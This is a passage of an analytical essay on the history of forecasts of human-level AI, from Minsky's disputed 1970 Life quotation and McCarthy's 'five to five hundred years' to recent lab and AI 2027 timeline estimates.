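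A better argument is that Darrach claimed to have repeated the forecast to other researchers before he published it. AI was a small field, and Feigenbaum recalls in the article by Kuipers and colleagues that "almost everyone in the field knew almost everyone". Inventing a quotation and then showing it to Minsky's colleagues would have been reckless, because one of them might have told him. But if Raphael was right that Darrach made up quotations, Darrach may have invented the researchers' replies too.

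Minsky also had a motive to deny the remark even if he had made it. His colleagues thought the dates were wishful thinking, and the article made him sound like a prophet of doom to a very large audience. He might have protested almost as loudly if the quotation had been accurate, so his protest is weaker evidence of a misquotation than it first appears.

Minsky's character is mixed evidence about whether the quotation is accurate. Electronics (1967), a trade magazine, reported that he generally avoided the word "robot" because of its sensational science-fiction implications, and liked to call the machine he was working on a "visually controlled manipulator". Someone that careful about wording seems unlikely to have promised Life a machine with incalculable powers.

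But Minsky could also be reckless in conversation. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, the science journalist John Horgan (2026) recalls that before he visited Minsky in 1993, a former associate begged him not to take advantage of Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances". The associate advised him to ask Minsky whether he meant a remark, and not to use it unless Minsky said it three times. The warning came 23 years after the Life interview, so it is only a hint about how Minsky talked in 1970. Still, a magazine could end up printing such a person's jokes and provocations as forecasts.

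### What probably happened

Most likely, Minsky mentioned a short date for human-level machines, perhaps to provoke or on a condition such as enough money and people, and Darrach left out whatever qualified it. This would explain the odd details and Minsky's anger, and it matches what Darrach seems to have done with the ramp.

This is a guess, and it would not be very surprising if the quotation were a complete fabrication. Muehlhauser could not trace any version of the line "four to four hundred years", from McCarthy or from Minsky, to before 1977, which weakens the further guess that Minsky said it to Darrach and that Darrach kept only the lower end.

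For the question of whether researchers ever predicted human-level AI so soon, it isn't enough that Minsky spoke the words. He also had to mean them. Write W for Minsky having used roughly the words in Life, and E for his having sincerely thought human-level AI more likely than not by 1978. If the quotation is the only reason to believe E, then

P(E) is about P(W) × P(E given W).

If, for illustration, there is an even chance that Minsky used roughly those words, and an even chance that he was serious if he did, the probability that he made a sincere forecast is about 25%. His optimism might justify a higher figure, and his 1967 forecast of a "generation" might justify a lower one. A figure above 50% would require a good deal of trust in Darrach.

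Minsky rejected the forecast that Life attributed to him, so the quotation is weak evidence that he endorsed it. Still, it would go too far to say that he certainly never made it. The rebuttal, or Darrach's notes if he kept any, could still change this assessment.

### "Give us 15 years"

The more moderate reply of Minsky's colleagues, "give us 15 years", has the same source as the Minsky quotation, so people who distrust the quotation have reason to doubt the reply too, even if it sounds more like what sensible researchers would have said. Darrach didn't name anyone who gave that reply or report how many people he had asked. No one is known to have denied it, but nobody had much reason to, since he didn't attribute it to anyone in particular.

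It is also unclear whether the speakers were making a forecast. "Give us 15 years" may have meant that they expected to succeed by 1985. Their research depended on the Pentagon, so they may equally have been asking for patience or for fifteen years of funding.

If the remark was accurate and the speakers meant it as a forecast, a typical horizon among the researchers Darrach met was nearly twice the longest one he attributed to Minsky, and outside the ten-year limit for a short-horizon forecast. It would also be close to the sixteen years in Good's 1962 guess and the twenty in Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction. This would count against the idea that AI researchers always said "five years", because many of them thought three to eight years was too soon even in 1970, near the peak of the early enthusiasm.

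The speakers would still have been badly wrong, since nobody had built such a machine by 1985. They would also have been more optimistic than most of the computer scientists who answered the 1972 survey. That wouldn't be surprising, because the AI researchers Darrach named were mostly at a few leading laboratories, and a writer looking for a machine with a mind of its own had good reason to seek out enthusiasts.

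### Changes in the wording

Even a careful source has slightly misquoted the passage. In the magazine, the machine "will begin to educate itself", but Muehlhauser, who consulted the original and lists Darrach's mistakes, quotes it as "will be able to educate itself". The magazine's wording predicts that the machine will start educating itself, while Muehlhauser's predicts only that it could. The dates are the same in both, so the difference matters little, but the wording is worth checking against the scan.

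Some present-day versions are less exact. *This week in The History of AI* omits the word "from" and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog", and Boys Who Cried AI's *Marvin Minsky* records the range as a single prediction for 1978.

Another remark attributed to Minsky may have changed much more. Life quoted him as warning, without giving a date, that people might never regain control once computers had taken it, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". According to American Heritage (2001), he added to his 1967 forecast that "within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets". He may have made both remarks on different occasions. But if the second is a garbled version of the first, the retelling added a ten-year time frame and moved the remark from 1970 to 1967.

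## Letters, funding proposals and recollections

A researcher who would never publish a prediction of human-level AI within five years might still make one to a friend or a potential funder. A few letters, memos and emails of this kind have survived. Recollections from decades later need more caution, because by then people knew how things had turned out.

### McCarthy's letter to Michie

On 21 April 1972 John McCarthy, by then at Stanford University, wrote to Donald Michie, the founder of Edinburgh University's machine intelligence department, about a conference to be held that year at Serbelloni, on Lake Como. Powell, in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, describes the conference as a meeting of ten machine intelligence researchers about the social implications of their work. McCarthy used eleven numbered points to set out the position he would take there.

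His first point was that it is probably possible to write programs "more intelligent than humans in every way". His second was that nobody knew how long this would take, because some fundamental discoveries were still missing and researchers had most likely not even identified the fundamental problems. It might need a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's. He wrote that it might take five hundred years, "but it may be only five years".

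A leading AI researcher did write that AI above human level was possible in five years, but the same sentence also gave five hundred years, and he prefaced both figures by saying that he didn't know. He would have been endorsing a date within seven years only if he meant that more than half of his probability lay in the first two years of that 495-year range.

McCarthy didn't say how likely he thought any part of the range was. One way to fill the gap is to treat each doubling of the time as equally likely. The chance of success within t years, for t between 5 and 500, is then

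P(t) = log(t/5) / log(100).

This gives a probability of about 7% for seven years, 15% for ten, and 50% for fifty. Spreading the probability evenly over the years gives 0.4% for seven years and 50% for about 250. Neither assumption comes from the letter, but it is hard to think of a natural one that would make the letter a short-term forecast.

The rest of the letter also suggests that he didn't expect success soon. He wrote that researchers were "still quite a ways" from getting any help from AI in scientific work, and that existing attempts at self-improving systems were too primitive to be dangerous. He thought policy on human-level AI could wait until people knew more about it, and he doubted that the conference was worth holding.

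That advice seems inconsistent with his own range, since even a 7% chance of such a machine by 1979 would seem to justify a meeting. McCarthy answered that anyone who understood intelligence well enough to build it would also understand the consequences much better. Powell finds the same pattern among the researchers at the conference, who predicted risks from their work but put off any action to an uncertain future.

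The letter is private only in a limited sense, because McCarthy was planning to say all this to a room of colleagues. It helps date his best-known remark, since it predates by five years the 1977 article that Muehlhauser had found, in which McCarthy also asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. It also makes it a little easier to believe that Minsky knew the line when Life interviewed him in 1970, since McCarthy was using it within 17 months of the Life article.

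McCarthy kept using this range for decades. In 1978 a reporter wrote that he applied it to domestic robots, and in 1981 Minsky quoted him as saying "four to 400 years". On slides from March 2004, McCarthy wrote that human-level AI would arrive in "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." On the same slides, he rejected the idea, which he attributed to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, that AI performance doubles every two years. Someone who quoted only the lower number could accuse McCarthy of saying "five years" for 32 years, but the number stayed the same because he didn't base it on any measure of progress.

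### What McCarthy told his funders

One would most expect to find an exaggerated deadline in a request for money. McCarthy's laboratory depended on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a file dated December 1972, he drafted notes "aimed at justifying" the agency's continued support for AI research and for his own project.

The notes contain the fullest explanation of his range. By then he thought it clear that human-level intelligence required at least one major stroke of genius. After that, it might take only a few more years, or it might need many further discoveries. He concluded that "all we can do is say" it would take between five and five hundred years. Five years is evidently how long it would take if that stroke of genius came almost at once and nothing else went wrong.

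McCarthy told the agency that nobody was close to a machine with all the human abilities, and that AI was a long-term research project like physics or chemistry. He also had a motive for saying this, because without a deadline the project couldn't be faulted for being late. Even so, if he had privately believed that human-level AI was five years away, these notes would have been an obvious place to say so.

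A few months later he wrote a memo on the state of the field, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), which he said was "independent of the problem of support". He remained confident that machines would eventually do any intellectual task humans can do. But he wrote that no one understood intelligence well enough to define a programme with a substantial probability of producing it "in a specific time". He compared the task to using DNA to design an artificial animal that had chosen properties and would breed true. He called progress in theory disappointingly slow.

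McCarthy was more willing to promise limited products. He thought human-level vision was out of reach of any development programme, but useful vision for industry, cars or the military was probably achievable. Two years later he revised the memo as *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1975), changing "high intelligence" to "high general intelligence" and adding that several other specialised applications were within reach. He still gave no date for the general goal.

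One man wrote all of these papers, and they survive because an online archive kept files from his laboratory's computers. The laboratories at MIT, Carnegie-Mellon and SRI also had to justify their budgets, and their proposals may have been less careful. Patrick Winston's complaint about "ever-increasing exaggeration" suggests that some of them were, though he didn't say whether the exaggeration involved dates.

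### A ten-year bet on chess

McCarthy was willing to set deadlines for some predictions. In August 1968, at a cocktail party during an AI conference in Edinburgh, he lost a game of chess to David Levy, the reigning Scottish champion. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), McCarthy remarked that a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500, then worth $1,250, that McCarthy was wrong. McCarthy and Michie, who was sitting nearby, each took half of the bet.

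According to Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*, two more researchers joined later, Seymour Papert of MIT and Ed Kozdrowicki of the University of California, Davis, and the total more than doubled. The two accounts differ slightly about when Michie joined. Both were written after the events, but the terms are not in serious doubt, because Levy played the match and published a letter about the payments.

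The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as writing that until 1977 no program was good enough to make a challenge match worthwhile. In August and September 1978 he played CHESS 4.7, which ran on a mainframe, in Toronto and won. Levy reported in February 1979 that McCarthy, Michie and Papert had paid promptly and that Kozdrowicki had not paid, despite several telephone calls and letters. Levy won a second, five-year bet in 1984. The program Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989, 21 years after the party.

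A bet is better evidence of belief than a remark to a reporter. This one seems to have been at even money, and someone who accepts an even-money bet ought to think he has a better than even chance of winning, though he may also just be annoyed at having lost a game. So this was probably a sincere ten-year forecast by at least two and perhaps four AI researchers, and it was wrong by a factor of two. They made it nine months after Simon and Newell's ten-year deadline for a computer world champion had run out, which is fairly striking, although a Scottish champion is an easier target.

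None of this applies to human-level AI, for reasons McCarthy gave in his own notes. In 1972 he listed chess among the tasks that machines could do, to a limited extent, with mechanisms researchers already understood. He could estimate a date for such a task by looking at existing programs and guessing how fast they would improve. He thought the main mechanisms of general intelligence were unknown, so he had nothing to extrapolate from. He could therefore bet money on ten years for chess and, less than four years later, refuse to choose between five years and five hundred for human-level AI.

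### The Dartmouth proposal and how McCarthy remembered it

The funding proposal that gave AI its name is often mocked. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) sought funding for a ten-person summer project to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" in one or more of these problems in a summer.

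That was optimistic, but the organisers aimed for an advance in at least one area and did not promise to finish any of them. Their larger claim was a conjecture that every feature of intelligence can "in principle" be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They attached no year to it and did not say anywhere in the proposal when a machine would match a person.

They also acknowledged having only partial results on networks of artificial neurons, which they said needed more theory, and on measuring how hard a calculation is. They suspected that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but thought the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of those machines. *In the beginning, Dartmouth created the AI and the hype*, a blog post about the proposal, records that its writer had known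 the proposal only for its "absurd optimism" and came away impressed by the rest.

The proposal survives, and two of McCarthy's later recollections are close to it. In 1987 he wrote that he had thought several people working full time for a summer "might make significant progress". According to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, he said at a symposium in July 2006 that the organisers had hoped for "substantial advances".

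Three months later, McCarthy wrote in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that "My hope for a breakthrough towards human-level AI was not realized at Dartmouth". He blamed the Rockefeller Foundation, which gave only half the money requested, and above all the participants, who came at different times and stuck to their own research. Fifty years after the workshop, he thought a breakthrough still needed new ideas.

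If this memory is accurate, McCarthy privately hoped for more than the organisers had put in the proposal. But the breakthrough he hoped for would have been only a step towards human-level AI. His hope also fits what he told Michie in 1972, since someone who thinks the problem needs a stroke of genius can reasonably hope for one in any particular summer without thinking it likely.

### Moravec on Stanford, and Hillis on MIT

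The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in a 1988 book, which Muehlhauser quotes, that McCarthy set out in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine at Stanford within ten years. Moravec, who knew the Stanford laboratory well from his time there as a graduate student, called the goal "then-plausible". If McCarthy did have this goal, it would be the shortest timeline for human-level AI linked to any of the field's founders, apart from the Life quotation.

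Moravec was a teenager in 1963, so he must have heard about the goal from someone else or inferred it, and he was writing 25 years later. The goal of human-level AI is easy to believe, since McCarthy wrote in his 2004 slides that all the early workers in AI had it. The ten-year timeline is doubtful, because no statement of it by McCarthy from the 1960s seems to have turned up.

Moravec could still be right despite McCarthy's later caution. The letter to Michie came nine years after the founding, and McCarthy could have lost his early optimism and moved to "five to 500" by then. The chess bet shows that in 1968 he found ten years a natural length for a prediction. The story of a ten-year goal may also have grown out of something like the bet, or out of a plan for the laboratory. An original proposal from 1963 would settle the question, but even if it confirmed the goal, ten years is outside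 the five-to-seven-year range.

Danny Hillis, who later designed supercomputers, had a recollection of MIT that is even harder to read as a forecast. He visited its AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and found the field in "explosive growth". The next sentence in Pamela McCorduck's history, which Muehlhauser quotes, is a question about whether general-purpose intelligence could be far off. By the time Hillis joined the laboratory as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and methods that had worked in simple demonstrations didn't seem to scale up.

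Hillis's recollection describes the mood well and is useful evidence that the whole field had not become less optimistic by 1973. McCarthy was complaining about slow progress at Stanford at almost the same time. But the recollection can't go in a list of dated forecasts, because Hillis was a new student, he was remembering it much later, and "far off" could mean five years or thirty.

### Emails from inside OpenAI

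Some private documents from the recent period contain specific numbers. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Elon Musk, one of its founders and funders, left in 2018 and later sued. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects early emails released through the court case and in OpenAI's own posts.

The most important email for dates is one that Ilya Sutskever, a leading neural network researcher and OpenAI co-founder, sent to Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, on 12 July 2017. OpenAI (2024) published it as part of its dispute with Musk. Sutskever expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for the next four to five years, or at least 10,000 times faster in total. He wrote that "in as little as four years" an overnight experiment could use so much computing power that there would be "an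 actual chance of waking up to AGI, given the right algorithm". He added that finding the algorithm "will actually happen" within two to four further years of experiments.

Adding the two periods gives six to eight years, or mid-2023 to mid-2025. This is the closest match to "five to seven years" in any of these private papers, and Sutskever was certainly an AI researcher. Whether it counts as an endorsement depends on which half of his sentence is given more weight. He was flatly confident about the algorithm, but "as little as" makes the first four years a best case, and "an actual chance" may be well below even odds. The schedule also depended on a great deal of money, which he was requesting in the email. He wanted to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020.

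It is probably best described as a conditional forecast, with a best case of five to seven years, from someone who took the possibility very seriously. By mid-2025, no laboratory had a system that was widely accepted as AGI.

Sutskever often set firm short deadlines in his updates, which is a reason not to put too much weight on any one of them. In the same email he wrote that robotics "should be completely solved" within three years, which it wasn't. He also expected OpenAI to "completely solve" adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that fool a neural network, by the end of the following month, but they remained a problem for years. A month before that email, he had promised at least one of three difficult tricks with a robot hand within six months. Eighteen months after that promise, Sam Altman, another co-founder, was still listing the same tricks as demonstrations for the next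 quarter. Sutskever came closer when he gave his team a month to master a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2, as its program beat the world's best players in two months.

Sutskever wrote that "several key ideas" for AGI were still missing, such as how to build a curious system, or one that copes with situations unlike its training. McCarthy had made much the same admission and concluded that nobody could name a date, but Sutskever expected the ideas to come once researchers had enough hardware to run big experiments in seven to ten days. He compared them to physicists, who he thought would quickly work out the universe with a big enough particle accelerator. He also thought slow computers might explain all of AI's past failures. His willingness to give a number of years depended on this argument, which was nearly the opposite of what the organisers of the Dartmouth project had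 believed.

He had been more cautious not long before. In February 2016 Musk guessed that the chance of the rival laboratory DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would likely pass 10% in two to three years, though perhaps not 50%. Musk is not an AI researcher, and he was not endorsing a five-to-seven-year timeline. Sutskever replied that several unsolved problems stood between the field and "full human level AI", and he gave no date.

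The other dated statement is from Brockman, who told Musk in an email on 31 January 2018 that he and Sutskever could persuade respected people that AGI "can really happen" within ten years. He was describing how they raised money, and the claim that worked on donors and investors was that AGI *can* happen by January 2028. Brockman and Sutskever presumably believed at least that much, but the email doesn't show whether they thought it likely.

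These emails are a small and unusual sample. OpenAI chose the ones in its post to support its side of a dispute about who had wanted a for-profit company, and it redacted parts of them. Other laboratories have had less reason to release their internal records.

### A confidential talk in 2018

Some private forecasts may never become public. In an online discussion of Open Philanthropy's past views on AI timelines, one participant recalled a private 2018 talk by about two people whom the grant-maker treated as senior advisers or worked with closely. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important but not that it was dangerous.

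This recollection is almost useless as evidence of a forecast. The participant didn't name the speakers or give a number of years or a probability, and nobody else can check the story. "Short" might have meant five years or fifteen, and people can take a possibility seriously while thinking it unlikely. The speakers may not have been AI researchers.

Muehlhauser suspects that doubters kept quiet in the early decades, which may have made the public record of that period too optimistic. If some people in the 2010s kept short timelines to themselves because they worried about the effect of sharing them, the record of that decade could instead be too cautious.

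## Forecasts by people building general AI, 2000–2026

Sutskever's 2017 schedule stayed private for years, but other people who set out to build general AI after 2000 announced their deadlines. The clearest early example is Peter Voss, who in 2006 ran a small company trying to build AGI. In the first quarter of that year, Voss (2006) wrote, "No fundamental technology still needs to be invented". He was "convinced" that AGI would arrive in "less than ten years", and his company projected three to six.

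This forecast passes all five checks. Voss was working on the problem himself, he signed the article, and he didn't make the forecast depend on money. His company's range includes five and six years, which fall within the five-to-seven-year band. The only real doubt is which milestone he was forecasting. He also wrote about a "seed A.I. state", in which a system is ready to learn but hasn't yet learned much, and he may have meant that. But he expected the rest to take months rather than years, and to end in a machine substantially more capable than humans at purely cognitive tasks, so either reading gives about the same date.

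The company's projection covered early 2009 to early 2012, and Voss's ten years ended in early 2016. Nobody had built such a machine by the end of either period. Voss was probably also wrong about the technology, since the transformer was introduced in 2017.

### Ben Goertzel's ten years

Voss belonged to a small group that settled on "artificial general intelligence" as the title for a book. According to TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*, the others included Ben Goertzel, who was editing the book, and Shane Legg. Goertzel later found that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997. Goertzel has since predicted enough dates for human-level AI that people can check whether they keep moving later.

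In the mid-2000s he predicted that AGI would take ten years with ample funding. Its absence in the mid-2010s doesn't refute the forecast unless he got that funding.

He dropped the condition at a 2018 conference on human-level AI in Prague. The World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* quotes him as saying, "I believe we are less than ten years from creating human-level AI." Like Voss, he thought researchers probably already had the core algorithms and needed to connect them in different ways. That deadline falls in 2028 and has not yet passed. He also jokingly named 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday, and promised to delay the machine until then for the party, so that date should not be counted as a forecast.

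In early 2024 he told another conference that human-level AGI seemed "quite plausible" within "the next three to eight years", coincidentally the same range that *Life* attributed to Marvin Minsky in 1970. "Quite plausible" is weaker than "likely", but he thought 2029 or 2030 the most probable time, according to Al-Sibai's *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*. Later that year he told TechRadar that he thought it would take three to five years, which gives late 2027 to late 2029, though he didn't rule out one or two years.

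Between the mid-2000s and 2018, Goertzel's predicted date for AGI moved from about 2016 to about 2028. Ignoring the funding condition, that is almost exactly one year of delay for each year that passed, which fits the complaint that AGI is "always ten years away". The complaint fits his later forecasts poorly, because the date moved by only a year or two between 2018 and 2024.

### Shane Legg and 2028

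Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, has barely changed his predicted date. At the end of 2009, he wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) that for the past ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He must therefore have chosen that year in about 2000, when it was 25 years away.

In that post he replaced the single year with a range of probabilities. His most likely year was still about 2025, his average was 2028, and he was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. If he split the remaining 10% evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave AGI only about a 5% chance of arriving before 2018, so he was not predicting it within five to seven years.

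News reports describe him as having given even odds by 2028 for more than a decade, which is a statement about his median rather than his average. It holds up fairly well. At the end of 2011 he repeated the same average and most likely year, and said that his probabilities followed a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. For such a curve, with times counted from the day of the forecast,

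median = (most likely time)^(1/3) × (average time)^(2/3).

His forecast had a most likely time of 13 years and an average of 16, which gives a median of about 15 years, or 2027. In an interview from the same period, he said there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

He noted that the speed of the fastest computers had grown exponentially for decades, and he expected them to reach about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. By then, he thought, the obstacle would be finding the right algorithms, not computing power. He looked to neuroscience for hints. Researchers already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards, but the cortex was a "really tough nut to crack". He guessed that within ten years, deep belief networks (an early form of deep learning) and related methods would be powerful enough to do the cortex's job in an AGI.

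Some readers objected at once. Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% confident of an 18-year window when people with similar knowledge disagreed, and mentioned that Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed all the relevant fields had roughly similar estimates, but conceded that this was "quite likely a selection bias".

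Legg's forecast of AGI around 2028 became a short-horizon forecast only because time passed. The date was ten years away in 2018 and five to seven years away between 2021 and 2023. In autumn 2023, when it was about five years away, he explained his reasons for expecting AGI around then in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. Anyone who heard only that interview might have taken him for another researcher predicting AGI in five years, though his forecast was more than ten years old.

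In December 2025, Shane Legg gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* gives his definition, an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, which is very close to human-level AI as defined here. He expected "full AGI", which would also cover exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Since he still placed even minimal AGI in the future, his original forecast of 2025 had failed by his own account, though not by much for a forecast made 25 years ahead. It is too early to judge his 2028 forecast.

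### The leading laboratories

In the comments under his 2009 post, Legg wrote that most AGI researchers he knew had almost no internet presence and didn't mention AGI in their papers, "for fear of being labelled a crank". Published forecasts from that decade therefore came mainly from the few people willing to risk that label. By April 2025, however, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, according to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

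Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made the boldest forecast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's March 2025 advice to the US government: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written in an earlier essay that they could do anything a person can do through a computer, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

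This target is far above the ability of an average adult, and the horizon was about two years. The probability is less clear. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but Amodei and the company have also used phrases such as "could" and "pretty well on track". Redwood Research, an AI safety group, interpreted the forecast as about 50% likely. It proposed to call the forecast false if, at the start of July 2027, it was obvious that AI could not automate AI research, remote scientific work or most other remote office jobs. The forecast is therefore still open in early December 2026, with about seven months left.

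In an October 2026 interview with The Wall Street Journal Magazine, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a date for AGI. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he expects AGI, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) describes the same interview but reports that AGI *could* appear by 2028 or even 2029. Both report that he had shortened an earlier forecast, and neither gives a probability. Whether this is an endorsement depends on whether he expects AGI by then or only thinks it possible.

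The evidence for a forecast by Sam Altman of OpenAI is weaker because it is secondhand. Kokotajlo and colleagues include him among the three company heads who had predicted AGI within five years, but they don't give his wording, his definition of AGI or any probability. They also quote him as saying that OpenAI was aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", but he gives no date for that goal in the quotation.

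Daniel Kokotajlo, first author of *AI 2027*, made the most precise forecasts from inside a laboratory. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his median dates year by year. He later recalled that when he joined OpenAI in 2022, his median was 2029, about seven years away. By December 2022 it was 2027, about five years away. In February 2024, when his median was still 2027, he wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, "because that's about when we get to 50% chance of AGI".

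In 2022, Kokotajlo's median date for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was five to seven years away. That is almost exactly the forecast people accuse AI researchers of making. But he is better known as a forecaster than as a builder of AI systems, so a strict reader might not count him as an AI researcher. His median is also the date by which he gave such AI a 50% chance of arriving, so it is a borderline endorsement of the forecast.

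Median forecasts are also hard to score. Even forecasters with perfect judgement would see about half of their 50% predictions fail, so if someone gives AGI a 50% chance by 2027 and it doesn't arrive, that is very weak evidence of bias. A long series of such misses would be real evidence.

| Forecast | Target | Date named | Horizon in years | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voss, 2006 | AGI | 2009 to 2012, and before 2016 | 3 to 6, and under 10 | "Convinced" of under 10 |
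| Goertzel, mid-2000s | AGI | About 2016, if funded at once | 10 | Conditional on ample funding |
| Legg, end of 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Average 2028 | 18 | 90% between 2018 and 2036 |
| Goertzel, 2018 | Human-level AI | Before 2028 | Under 10 | "I believe" |
| Kokotajlo, December 2022 | AI at least as good as top experts | 2027 | About 5 | 50% |
| Goertzel, early 2024 | Human-level AGI | 2027 to 2032 | 3 to 8 | "Quite plausible" |
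| Goertzel, late 2024 | Human-level AGI | 2027 to 2029 | 3 to 5 | "I personally think" |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Nobel-level AI in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 | About 2 | "We expect" |
| Legg, December 2025 | Typical human cognitive tasks | By 2028 | About 2 | 50% |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Broad human-level cognition | 2028 or 2029 | 2 to 3 | "Expects" or "could" |

### AI 2027 and its revisions

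*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story of how AI might develop, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes vastly superhuman. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, though many readers took the title as a firm prediction. The authors' medians were later. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. The most likely year can come before the median because the probability declines slowly over later decades. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still expect AGI to take longer.

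Newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a new median, so they overstated the delay. The medians did move later, though. Kokotajlo's went from 2028 in February 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, so his forecast date receded faster than time passed. Lifland's went from 2031 to 2035 between April and November 2025.

Over a longer period, however, both men moved their dates earlier as AI improved, rather than repeatedly saying "five years". On the AI Futures Project's rough reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, when he discounted short forecasts because he thought people interested in AI were "biased toward / selected for" them. He moved to 2050 in 2022 after finding he had badly underestimated progress on two tests of language models.

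The group has also compared the story with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace on measurable quantities, and they later raised this to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

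### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, explains its method in enough detail for others to repeat it. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides progress toward superintelligence into three stages.

The first stage ends with an "Automated Coder", AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The forecasters start from a graph by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It shows the length of the longest software tasks that the best AI completes at least half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This length has grown exponentially for years. The forecasters extend the curve, guess what length would amount to an Automated Coder, and find the date when the curve reaches it. They then assume slower growth to allow for possible shortages of chips, investment and energy,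 and faster growth because AI speeds up its own development and because the length must become infinite if AI ever beats people at tasks of every length.

In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing good research directions and learning from experiments. When its taste matches the best human researcher's, the group calls it a Superhuman AI Researcher, and human AI researchers become obsolete. In the third stage, AI improves itself without them. One milestone on the way is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

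Only this later milestone clearly includes human-level AI, because a machine could be a superb AI researcher and still be poor at an accountant's job. The group calls its translation from skill at AI research to general ability "very rough", so its dates for coding and AI research are better founded than those for general ability.

A computer runs the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, producing a spread of dates. Some values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Each forecaster then adjusts the result by judgement. In December 2025, for instance, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data.

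In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a method that is simple enough to do by hand. Call the speed-up that AI gives to programmers U, so that U = 2 means they work twice as fast. The method assumes that the gain, U − 1, doubles at regular intervals of d months. If U is now U₀, then after t months

U − 1 = (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d).

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and 21 months after August 2026 is May 2028.

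The answer depends heavily on the guesses. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and lengthening the doubling time from five months to ten has almost the same effect. Kokotajlo's five months was already a cautious reading of surveys in which Anthropic's employees reported their coding speed-up rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months.

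The group got similar dates from coding speed-ups, task lengths and AI companies' revenue, and found the agreement somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people guessed the key quantities in all three. They acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them, though they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the numbers.

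### The update of November 2026

Less than three months later, the group changed its forecasts sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (They may have calculated this as two to the power of 0.8, which is about 1.7.) Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November.

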